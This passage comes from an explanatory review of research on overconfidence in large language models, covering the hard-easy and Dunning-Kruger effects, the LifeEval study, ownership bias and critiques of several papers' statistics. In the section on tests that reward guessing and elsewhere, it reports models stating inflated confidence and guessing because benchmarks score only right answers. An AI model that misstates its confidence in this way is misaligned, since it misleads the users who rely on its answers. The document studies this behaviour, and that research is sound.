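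The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four, as the hard-easy effect predicts. But they were much more overconfident on the logic puzzles than on the two harder sets. The sets differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty, so the table alone can't show that difficulty caused the differences in overconfidence.

HaluEval was an unusual test because the models rated answers they were given instead of writing their own. The researchers told each model that it had written the answer earlier and asked only how likely it was to be right. About half the answers were deliberately false. OpenAI's o3 gave an average confidence of 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave 60%, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, was far more overconfident at 96%.

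The logic puzzles show a Dunning-Kruger pattern among the models. Four models solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles and were slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved between 29% and 45% and overestimated themselves by about 41 points, with an average confidence of 78%. As in Kruger and Dunning's data, the low scorers rated themselves lower than the high scorers did, but still far too high.

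Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 of 230 puzzles to which every model gave a usable reply. With so few puzzles, chance could move a model's score by about 5 points in either direction, far too little to explain a 41-point gap.

### Setting the difficulty in advance

Michael and colleagues wrote the 808 questions in LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the question easier.

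The questions do not concern real people, so no guess is simply right or wrong. The researchers instead worked out the chance that each guess would be right from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which give the share of people of each age and sex who die within a year. The chance that someone who has reached age *a* will die at age *i* is the chance of surviving each year in between, multiplied by the chance of dying at *i*:

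P(dies at i) = (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a+1)) × … × (1 − q(i−1)) × q(i)

Here q(i) is the chance that a person who reaches age *i* dies before the next birthday. Suppose, in round numbers, that q is 6% for men aged 80, 7% at 81 and 8% at 82. A man who has reached 80 then has a 6% chance of dying at 80, a 0.94 × 0.07 = 6.6% chance at 81, and a 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.08 = 7.0% chance at 82. If a model guesses 81 and the margin is one year, the guess covers all three ages. It has about a 20% chance of being right, so a well-calibrated model would state 20% confidence.

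With a margin of one year, the models' guesses had an average 9.6% chance of being right, but their confidence averaged 34.2%. With a margin of 20 years, the chance of being right averaged 92.0% and confidence averaged 80.5%. The chance of being right rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46. The same models went from overconfident to underconfident as the same kind of question became easier.

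This test avoids several faults that critics found in experiments on people. The life tables fixed the difficulty before any model answered, which rules out double-dipping. Scoring each guess by its exact chance of success removed luck from the scores. The researchers also did not pick the questions for being misleading.

Michael and colleagues defined the difficulty of a question as one minus the chance that the best possible guess is right. They then fitted a line to each model's results to see how much its overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 1 means the model's confidence does not change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means it falls as fast as the chance of success. The average slope was 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. On questions 50 points harder, a typical reasoning model was about 8 points more overconfident, and a typical chat model about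 37 points.

| Model | Type | Average chance of being right | Average confidence | Slope | Answers with strong signs of memorised life tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53% | 80% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48% | 60% | 0.94 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 54% | 72% | 0.87 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53% | 64% | 0.78 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 55% | 60% | 0.60 | 0% |
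| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54% | 50% | 0.33 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 54% | 64% | 0.19 | 35% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54% | 54% | 0.19 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54% | 53% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 54% | 53% | 0.09 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54% | 57% | 0.05 | 72% |

Subtracting the slope from 1 gives roughly the measure of sensitivity to difficulty that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used for people. By that measure, the reasoning models score about 0.83 and the chat models about 0.27. In the 1980 experiment, untrained people scored 0.37 and researchers who studied confidence scored 0.60. The tasks differ too much to rank people against models, but confidence changes too little with difficulty in both groups.

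The best possible guesses would have had an average 56.8% chance of being right, and all the models except the smallest came close to that. So differences in skill at guessing ages cannot explain why Claude Haiku 3 averaged 80% confidence and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 50%. The models differed in how well they judged the chance that their guesses were right.

Confidence and the true chance of success had an average correlation of 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The correlation measures how consistently confidence rises with the chance of success, and the slope measures whether it rises enough. If a model's confidence rose steadily from 45% to 55% as the true chance rose from 10% to 90%, the correlation would be perfect, but the slope would be almost 0.9. The reasoning models did well on both measures.

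Their advantage may come partly from memory. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge how strongly the written reasoning in each answer showed signs that the model knew the figures in the life tables. It found strong signs in 22% of answers, most of them from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that remembers the tables can work out the chance of success from them, which takes less self-knowledge than judging how reliable a rough guess is.

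When the researchers kept only answers with no sign of the tables, the average slopes hardly changed, at 0.197 for the reasoning models and 0.728 for the chat models. But three of the five reasoning models had fewer than 50 such answers each, so their slopes are weak evidence. The two Claude Sonnet models had 692 and 483, which makes their slopes much stronger evidence. Those slopes were 0.18 and 0.26, compared with 0.99 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.60 for GPT-4o. Some models can therefore follow difficulty well without having memorised the tables.

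Reasoning is a plausible cause of the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the reasoning models were also mostly newer and more capable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, can also reason at length before answering, and its slope was like those of the reasoning models.

LifeEval also makes difficulty unusually easy to see, because each question states the margin, and a guess is obviously more likely to be within 20 years of the truth than within one. Logic puzzles have no such cue. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed difficulty fairly well on LifeEval, but on the logic puzzles they got 42% and 45% right, with average confidence of 81% and 71% respectively. A low slope on LifeEval therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will be low on problems that are too hard for it.

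### Comparing weak models with strong ones

LifeEval was built to test the hard-easy effect. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, looked for the Dunning-Kruger pattern instead. They gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four well-known tests. The models answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported standard deviation of confidence | Largest standard deviation possible |
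|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +18.6 points | 16.1 | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 points | 41.0 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27.0 points | 6.8 | 14.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72.4 points | 9.4 | 20.3 |

Ghosh and Panday concluded that poorly performing models are markedly more overconfident and that calibration improves progressively with performance. The four models don't quite follow that order, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but also less overconfident. Even if accuracy and overconfidence were unrelated, four models would come at least this close to the predicted order about one time in six.

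The claim therefore depends heavily on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose scores look wrong. It got 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best of four endings for a passage. Random guessing would get 25%, and over 1,500 questions that score would rarely vary by more than 2 or 3 points. Something could have steered the model away from the right answers, but a scoring fault is much more likely, such as a program that misread the format of its replies. Such a fault could also have lowered its scores on the other tests, including 3.9% on trivia questions.

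Without Kimi K2, the other three models show no clear pattern between accuracy and overconfidence. The most accurate was overconfident by 19 points, the next by 11 and the least accurate by 27.

The reported standard deviations of confidence are also impossible. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is largest when every answer gets either 0 or 100, and it then equals √(m × (100 − m)), where m is the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 99.5 allows at most 7.1, but Ghosh and Panday report 16.1. Claude Haiku 4.5's average of 86.0 allows at most 34.7, but they report 41.0. Either some of the recorded numbers lay outside the scale, or the averages and standard deviations come from different sets of answers.

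The paper cites the spread of 41.0 as evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question, but the correlations it reports between confidence and correctness give little support to that. The correlation was 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, lower than the 0.175 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the paper describes as rigid. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four models, it was 0.011, which is not distinguishable from zero.

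The results are better evidence for the hard-easy effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99.9% confidence both on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on the trivia questions, but got 92% of the science questions right and only 60% of the trivia. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 99.5% confidence on both and got 88% and 57% right. The models wrote their trivia answers in their own words, so automatic scoring may have missed some right ones. Even so, each model's confidence stayed near 100% on both tests, so it can't have been following difficulty.

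*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), offers a better comparison of weak and strong models. They tested 12 models on 655 questions from medical licensing exams in five specialties, each in its original wording and in two paraphrases. For each question, the models divided 100% confidence among the four options.

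The three most accurate models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, got 72% to 74% right and were underconfident by 3 to 11 points. The four least accurate got 46% to 51% right and were overconfident by 30 to 34 points. Among the models in between, GPT-4 got 66% right and was overconfident by 18 points, while Qwen2-72B got 58% right and its average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. Across the 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and overconfidence was about −0.85.

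Much of that correlation comes from the way overconfidence is calculated, as confidence minus accuracy. Even if the models' confidence had been unrelated to their accuracy but had varied as much as it did, the correlation would have been about −0.7. But the pattern is too large to come from chance variation in the scores, and it does not depend on one doubtful model.

Omar and colleagues make the stronger claim that worse models are more confident in absolute terms, which resembles the popular version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. They report a correlation of −0.40 between accuracy and the models' confidence in their correct answers, with a p-value of 0.001. The p-value is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if there were none. The reported p-value is consistent with counting each of the 12 models' results in five specialties as a separate case, which gives 60 cases,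 but results from the same model are not independent. With one average per model, the correlation is about −0.43 but the p-value is about 0.17, so 12 models are too few to establish the claim.

The weak models' confidence also differed less between right and wrong answers. The six best models averaged 72.5% confidence when they were right and 69.4% when they were wrong. For the six weakest, the figures were 79.6% and 79.5%. In the puzzle experiment by McIntosh and colleagues, the poorer performers' confidence also distinguished less well between right and wrong answers.

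### Confidence in programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, from common ones such as Python and JavaScript to rare ones such as Ceylon. The study looked for the effect both between models of different ability and within a single model, between languages it knows well and languages it knows badly. Psychologists would call the comparison within one model a test of the hard-easy effect.

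The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave each answer a number from 0 to 1. For relative confidence, the model saw pairs of questions and chose the one in each pair it was more confident of answering. They treated these choices like the results of chess games, gave every question a rating, and rescaled the ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1.

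According to the researchers, weak models are overconfident while strong ones are well calibrated or even underconfident, and each model is most overconfident in the languages it is weakest in. They base this on charts of confidence and accuracy, but the tables meant to quantify these claims measure overconfidence as absolute confidence minus relative confidence, not as confidence minus accuracy.

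A relative confidence rating ranks the questions a model answers but does not estimate how often the model is right, so its average can be near the middle of the scale however accurate the model is.

| Language | Share right | Absolute confidence | Relative confidence | True overconfidence | Absolute minus relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0 points | 0.40 |
| COBOL | 50% | 80% | 0.45 | +30 points | 0.35 |

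This model is perfectly calibrated on Python and badly overconfident on COBOL, but the researchers' measure gives Python the higher score. The measure can therefore be higher where a model is less overconfident.

The published correlations between this measure and accuracy are positive, with a rank correlation of 0.775. Read literally, they mean that overestimation grows with skill, the reverse of the Dunning-Kruger pattern. The paper also describes overestimation as "higher for models and domains that are more high performing", which contradicts its headline claim. Since the measure is faulty, the tables are not good evidence for either conclusion.

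The table that should compare models has another fault. Its figures for the six models match its figures for the 37 languages to the last digit, including a p-value of about 0.00000002 for the rank correlation. Six models can be ranked in only 720 orders, so an exact two-sided test on their ranks can't give a p-value below 2 in 720, or about 0.003. The published value is in line with what 37 items would give. It looks as though the researchers copied the results for languages into the rows for models.

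Most of their further tests use the same measure. They treated different personas, paraphrased prompts and repeated samples from a model as separate participants, and found correlations from 0.71 to 0.82. They also trained models on particular programming languages and found a correlation of 0.92 for models trained on one language, compared with 0.775 before training. They describe this as a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect, but positive correlations on this measure don't support that description, whatever their size.

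The claim that models are more overconfident in rare languages is based on a correlation between confidence and rankings of how popular each language is. This correlation also leaves out accuracy. A model could be less confident in rare languages and still be overconfident in them, or its lower confidence could match its accuracy exactly.

The charts may still show a real effect, since confidence that falls too little in unfamiliar languages would agree with LifeEval. The researchers could test this for each model by correlating its accuracy on one set of questions with its confidence minus accuracy on a separate set. They acknowledge that several explanations of the human effect, such as people's flattering beliefs about themselves, do not directly apply to models.

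### Models and people on the same questions

None of these comparisons included people answering the same questions. For *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited participants online to answer the same questions as the models. They generated yes-or-no questions by applying rules of logic to facts in Wikidata, a public database. For example, given that Haruki Murakami did not win the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, a program can derive that a claim that he won it is false. The models had probably not seen these exact questions in training.

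Five models answered 10,000 questions. The people each answered ten from a subset of 2,000.

| Judge | Share right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 61% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 63% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% |
| People | 66% | 70% |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 but far less overconfident. They said they were only guessing on nearly 35% of their answers. The models' confidence varied little with their accuracy. Four of them averaged 94% or 95% confidence, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%, so the least accurate model was bound to be the most overconfident.

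GPT-3.5's score needs the same caution as Kimi K2's, because guessing on yes-or-no questions gets about 50%. The model may have favored one answer when the other was usually right. If so, its 59 points of overconfidence reflect confidence in biased answers more than a failure to recognize difficult questions. Even without GPT-3.5, four models overestimated themselves by 22 to 33 points.

Sun and colleagues use the term "Dunning-Kruger effect" for something else. They compared the same judge's more and less confident answers. People were right 81% of the time when they were certain and 54% of the time when they said 50%. Their accuracy thus fell by about 5 points for every 10-point drop in confidence, and their overconfidence shrank as they became less sure. GPT-4o, like people, was right about 80% of the time when it was certain. But the line that Sun and colleagues fitted to its answers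 falls by 26 points of accuracy for every 10-point drop in confidence. On that line, it would be right only about 54% of the time at 90% confidence, so its overconfidence grows from 20 points to 36.

They call this a stark example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, and say that more advanced models show it more strongly because their accuracy falls more steeply. But the Dunning-Kruger pattern compares judges of different skill, whereas this comparison sorts one judge's answers by confidence. A simpler explanation for the steep line is that GPT-4o's confidence falls within a narrow band near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

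Random error in the confidence people report would produce the human results, because it makes accuracy change less than confidence does. GPT-4o's accuracy instead changes more than its confidence. An engineer with past results could rescale its reported confidence so that 90% became 54%. The drop from 100% to 90% would then be a useful warning, though a limited one, because confidence explained only about 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o's answers were right.

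People and models were also unsure about different questions. The correlation across questions between people's average confidence and the models' was only 0.08. Sun and colleagues argue that models pick up human biases because they learn from what people write. If the models had also picked up the human sense of which questions are hard, the correlation should have been much higher.

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether the models' overconfidence spreads to people. Participants answered a question and gave their confidence. Some then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, others saw the answer and the model's confidence, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could then revise their answer and confidence.

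Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised their confidence more. Their overconfidence, which had been about 4 points, grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence did not make people significantly more accurate. When that confidence was between 80% and 90%, the model's answers did not improve people's accuracy, but people still became more confident. They apparently took a number like 85% at face value, although for these models it signaled uncertainty.

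### Which claims survive

The claim that models show a hard-easy effect has the strongest support. It rests mainly on LifeEval, which set the difficulty in advance and scored each guess exactly, and the Gemini models' unchanging confidence on science and trivia questions is consistent with it. But the effect varies in strength between models. Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed with difficulty, while Claude Sonnet 3.7's tracked difficulty better than the confidence of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experts did on their own test.

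Weak models tend to overestimate themselves more than strong ones on the same questions. This holds for the logic puzzles, the medical questions and the yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't depend on Ghosh and Panday's figures or on the tables of the code study. But it is hardly a separate discovery from the hard-easy effect. When confidence varies less from model to model than accuracy does, weak models will be the most overconfident, for the same arithmetical reason that produces the hard-easy effect across tests. There are exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4's extreme confidence in false answers that it believed were its own.

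None of these results shows that the cause Kruger and Dunning proposed for people also applies to models. That would require evidence that weak models have less information and also use it less well. The small differences in confidence between right and wrong medical answers could occur whether or not weak models use their information less well.

The claim that models are more overconfident than people rests on one kind of question and on models that are now old. Newer models do not all err in the same direction. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports how accurately and how confidently recent models named the author of a text, such as a story, a scientific paper or a Reddit comment. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the right person 5% of the time, with an average confidence of 43%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were underconfident. They named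 the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One model's overconfidence on a task therefore does not mean that others will be overconfident on it, and an organisation has to measure overconfidence for the model and task it has in mind.

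## The view that the human comparison misdescribes models

The names "hard-easy effect" and "Dunning-Kruger effect" describe patterns in averages, but they also suggest the causes that psychologists proposed for those patterns in people. A reader who learns that a chatbot shows the Dunning-Kruger effect may conclude that it flatters itself, or that it would judge itself better if it knew more. The objection to using these names for models is that a model's confidence has other origins and changes for reasons that would not affect a person, so the human explanations and remedies mislead.

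### Causes that need a person

Psychologists attribute part of people's overconfidence to their wish to think well of themselves, their hope that they have done well, and their frequent misjudgments of how well others do. Kruger and Dunning asked students how they ranked among their peers, so students could err just by misjudging the other students. Researchers usually ask a model only how likely its answer is to be right, which requires no comparison with others, and nobody has shown that models have a self-image to protect.

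*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* concedes much of this, although it keeps the human name. It lists three explanations of the human effect that don't apply directly to models: people's overly positive beliefs about themselves before a test, the mix of strong and weak performers in the human population, and people's lack of incentive to assess themselves accurately. It attributes models' overconfidence to technical factors such as training data and architecture. The paper is less clear on whether people and models share a mechanism, leaving the question open at one point and calling the mechanisms "fundamentally distinct" at another.

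The code researchers think only one explanation might apply to both people and models, which is that learning a skill includes learning to judge how well one has used it. This is close to the dual-burden account. For future work, they suggest training models in several ways and checking whether accuracy and the ability to judge answers always improve together. Kruger and Dunning's logic lesson was a test of this kind on people. Researchers could run it more cleanly on models, because they can train one copy and leave an identical copy unchanged.

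Models' lack of human motives is a weaker objection to the comparison than it may seem. When Ehrlinger and colleagues paid people for accurate estimates, the estimates did not improve, so wishful thinking was not a well-supported cause of people's misjudgments either. The dual-burden argument requires no such motive, only that people who see nothing wrong with their work assume it is fairly good. A model could behave the same way if its training had left it with high confidence by default.

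### Tests that reward guessing

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. They then train it to follow instructions and write replies that people prefer, which researchers call instruction tuning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the tests developers rely on after the first stage push models toward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

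Base models are often well calibrated, because predicting text well requires accurate probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but not afterwards. Kalai and colleagues explain why later training doesn't teach models to admit doubt:

1. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know".
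2. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Guessing scores better whenever there is any chance of being right.
3. Developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and models, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer mistakes, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

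Students face the same incentive in exams, and some bluff. But Kalai and colleagues argue that people also learn outside school that expressing doubt is useful, while models are always in "test-taking" mode. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question and penalising mistakes. If a right answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a wrong answer must lose three points for a model to benefit from answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A model with probability p of being right then scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is above 75%. When the scoring rule was included in the questions, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

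This is a good explanation of why models give wrong answers when they could decline to answer, but it doesn't fully explain why they state high confidence. A test that scores only the answer doesn't reward a model for reporting high confidence, so the model could guess and then report 20% without losing marks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says that tests don't directly cause false statements but only help them persist. Researchers have to compare a model's stated confidence before and after training to find out how training changes it.

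### The effect of instruction tuning on calibration

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made this comparison for six open models, two each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects and measured confidence in four ways. They scored the model's confidence in all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the scored answers were wrong. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) of the six models.

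| How the researchers measured confidence | Base models | Instruction-tuned models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the four options | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an option is right | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Calibration got worse on all four measures, while average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. On the dual-burden account, calibration should have improved, because people who gain skill should also judge their work better, as the weakest students did after Kruger and Dunning's logic lesson. Instruction tuning mostly changes how a model responds and teaches it few new facts, so this is not the clean test that the code researchers had in mind. Still, it shows that a developer can make a model more accurate and worse calibrated at the same time, which the human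 account would not predict.

Even before instruction tuning, the base models' stated percentages were much worse than their token probabilities. Some of this gap comes from the method, because the probabilities of four options can't add up to more than 100%, while a model can state 90% for each option in turn. But the gap in base models means that instruction tuning can't be the only cause of inflated stated confidence.

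Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention two explanations that other researchers have proposed for the harm done by preference training, in which a model learns to write the replies people prefer. One is that developers often train a separate model to score the replies, and this model tends to favour confident replies whether or not they are right. The other is that the training can concentrate probability on one favoured answer, leaving less for alternatives that may be correct.

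Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, found no uniform effect of preference training. Among the nine models he tested, a Qwen model that he lists as having had no such training was better calibrated than two Llama models that had. But the Qwen model has 32 billion parameters and the Llama models have 8 billion, so the difference may be due to size instead. Comparing the same model before and after preference training, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, gives much better evidence.

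### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models are especially confident in answers that appear to be their own. A chatbot receives a conversation as text that marks which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. The researchers put the same answer in either the model's part or the user's part, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right.

All six models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The gap averaged 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for phrases. It varied greatly between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35 points for the larger Qwen model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures.

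Because chatbots tend to agree with users, one would expect the opposite result. The researchers call their finding an ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to trust it. The models had not chosen these answers, since the researchers went through all four options in turn. So the bias depends on where the answer appears in the text, not on any memory of having worked it out. It may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence in the ready-made answers that Michael and colleagues told it were its own.

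The finding suggests an easy remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. On average this reduced ECE by 0.10 for the probability of "true", 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. The main test favours the remedy because only a quarter of the options were right, so almost anything that lowered confidence would reduce ECE. But ECE also fell, by 0.06 to 0.18 on average, on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without ready-made options. Even with the remedy, confidence remained too high. A model's confidence in four competing options should add up to 100%, but with the options presented as the user's, the totals still averaged between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure.

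People can also be attached to their own answers, but moving an unchanged answer to another line of the page could not make a person 35 points less sure of it. Models also often have two confidence scores that contradict each other, which people do not. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that the models it covers stated more than 80% confidence whether or not they were right, while their token probabilities were above 80% significantly more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Anyone who says that a model "thinks" it is right therefore has to specify which score they mean.

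### Sensitivity to difficulty and to an assigned role

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) based their experiment on Moore and Healy's quizzes. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o questions in physics, chemistry and biology at school, college and expert level, and concluded that the models were less sensitive to difficulty than people are.

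Claude 3 Sonnet got 90% of the school biology questions right and 29% of the expert physics questions. The published errors imply that its average confidence was about 90% on the biology questions and about 85% on the physics questions, assuming that it was overconfident at every confidence level in physics. This is a sensitivity of less than 0.1 on Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's measure, compared with 0.37 for their untrained participants.

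How far models fall short of people depends on which people they are compared with. Xu and colleagues compared the models with Moore and Healy's students, who estimated their total scores after each quiz. The students' estimates rose almost as much as their scores from the hard quizzes to the easy ones, a sensitivity of 0.88. This is far above what Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found when people rated single answers. Some newer models' confidence also follows difficulty closely, as the reasoning models' did on LifeEval. The comparison therefore describes three models from 2024 and doesn't establish a lasting difference between models and people.

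Xu and colleagues also proposed answer-free confidence estimation, a way to reduce overconfidence. They show the model ten questions and ask only how many it could answer correctly. In a separate request, they ask for the answers. The next table compares the ECE of this method with the ECE of asking for an answer and its confidence together.

| Model | School and college biology, asked together | School and college biology, answer-free | Expert questions, asked together | Expert questions, answer-free |
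|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The method more than halved the error on expert questions, where the models got between 29% and 69% right. On the biology questions, where they got about 90% right, it made calibration worse. It seems to lower confidence overall, which helps when confidence is too high. Only GPT-4o became clearly more sensitive to difficulty. Xu and colleagues report that the method cut GPT-4o's average error by 58%, but their table appears to swap the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Recalculating from the individual results gives 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude.

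On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 31% right and averaged 87% confidence when it gave its answers and confidence together. With the answer-free method, it got 36% right and averaged 25% confidence, so it went from overconfident to underconfident. The method also gives only one confidence figure for a group of questions, ten or five in the tests, so an organisation can't use it to decide which individual answers a person should check.

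In another experiment, Xu and colleagues told the models to answer the same questions in the role of an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models reported higher confidence as the expert and lower confidence as the layman, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers call this overplacement and underplacement, but the models were not judging how they compared with anyone else.

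Llama 3 and Claude 3 became underconfident when assigned the role of a person of a particular gender, race or age, again with little change in accuracy, while GPT-4o hardly changed. The details by race are unreliable. The paper reports in one place that models were more confident as an Asian person than in other racial roles, and in another that Llama was especially underconfident in that role.

A person's view of their own expertise may also affect how sure they feel, but that view comes from years of experience, and a single sentence cannot replace it. A model's stated confidence seems to partly reflect what the kind of person described in its prompt would be expected to say. The dual-burden and response-criteria accounts both start from a feeling of certainty about the answer, so this is hard to fit into either.

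### Estimates before and after a task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four chatbots: ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later Gemini), and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. The work took two years and covered five tasks: predicting American football games, predicting Oscar winners, identifying drawings, answering trivia questions and answering questions about life at a university. The human groups ranged from 109 to 502 people.

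Overall, the chatbots' confidence was about as accurate as people's, or slightly more so, and both were usually overconfident. The main difference was in how their estimates of their own scores changed after the task. People tended to lower their estimates after doing worse than they had predicted, but the chatbots, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often did not. In the most extreme case, reported in Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 drawings, identified 0.93 on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

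Moore and Healy's students, by contrast, gave much lower estimates after a hard quiz than before it. Even those who did very badly learned something from the attempt. The comparison isn't exact, because a hard quiz feels hard to everyone, while Gemini did far worse than ChatGPT on the same drawings. Gemini's failure may also have had a technical cause that didn't show in its written answers, such as trouble reading the image files.

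The ownership bias may be one reason why a chatbot's estimate would go up. If its twenty answers are still in the conversation when the researcher asks for the second estimate, they appear in the model's own part of the text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give extra confidence to answers placed there. Xu and colleagues likewise found lower confidence when no answers were present. Researchers could test this explanation by moving the answers to the user's part before asking. If it is right, looking back at finished work makes people's estimates more accurate but models' estimates less accurate, so asking a chatbot how well it did is a worse check than asking beforehand.

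### Different difficulties and no population

Questions that are hard for people can be easy for models, and vice versa. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many times D appears in "DEEPSEEK", where it appears once. DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate attempts, and other models gave answers as high as seven. The models read text as tokens, not letters, which makes this trivial task hard for them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells out the word first, counts letters reliably.

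Educational level is therefore a poor guide to how hard a question is for a model. Claude 3 Sonnet got 52% of the college physics questions right and 49% of the school ones. A three-point gap could easily be chance on sets of this size, but people would normally do much better on the school questions. To test a model for the hard-easy effect, a researcher has to sort questions by that model's own success rate, measured on separate answers, or calculate difficulty as Michael and colleagues did.

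The Dunning-Kruger pattern is also hard to apply to models because it compares groups within a population. The bottom quarter of six models is one or two models. The models are not a random sample, since developers choose which ones to release and often build several from the same data and methods. Because six models gave them little variety, the code researchers also assigned one model several personas and counted each as a participant. Xu and colleagues' results count against this solution. If a persona changes confidence but not accuracy, the new participants differ mainly in the confidence they report.

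### What carries over without a human cause

A defender of the comparison can accept all these differences and reply that the noise explanation doesn't depend on human psychology, only on confidence following accuracy loosely. Suppose a program reports 80% confidence in every answer. It is underconfident by 15 points on a set where it gets 95% right, and overconfident by 40 points on a set where it gets 40% right. The program shows a strong hard-easy effect, though it has no feelings of certainty or beliefs about itself.

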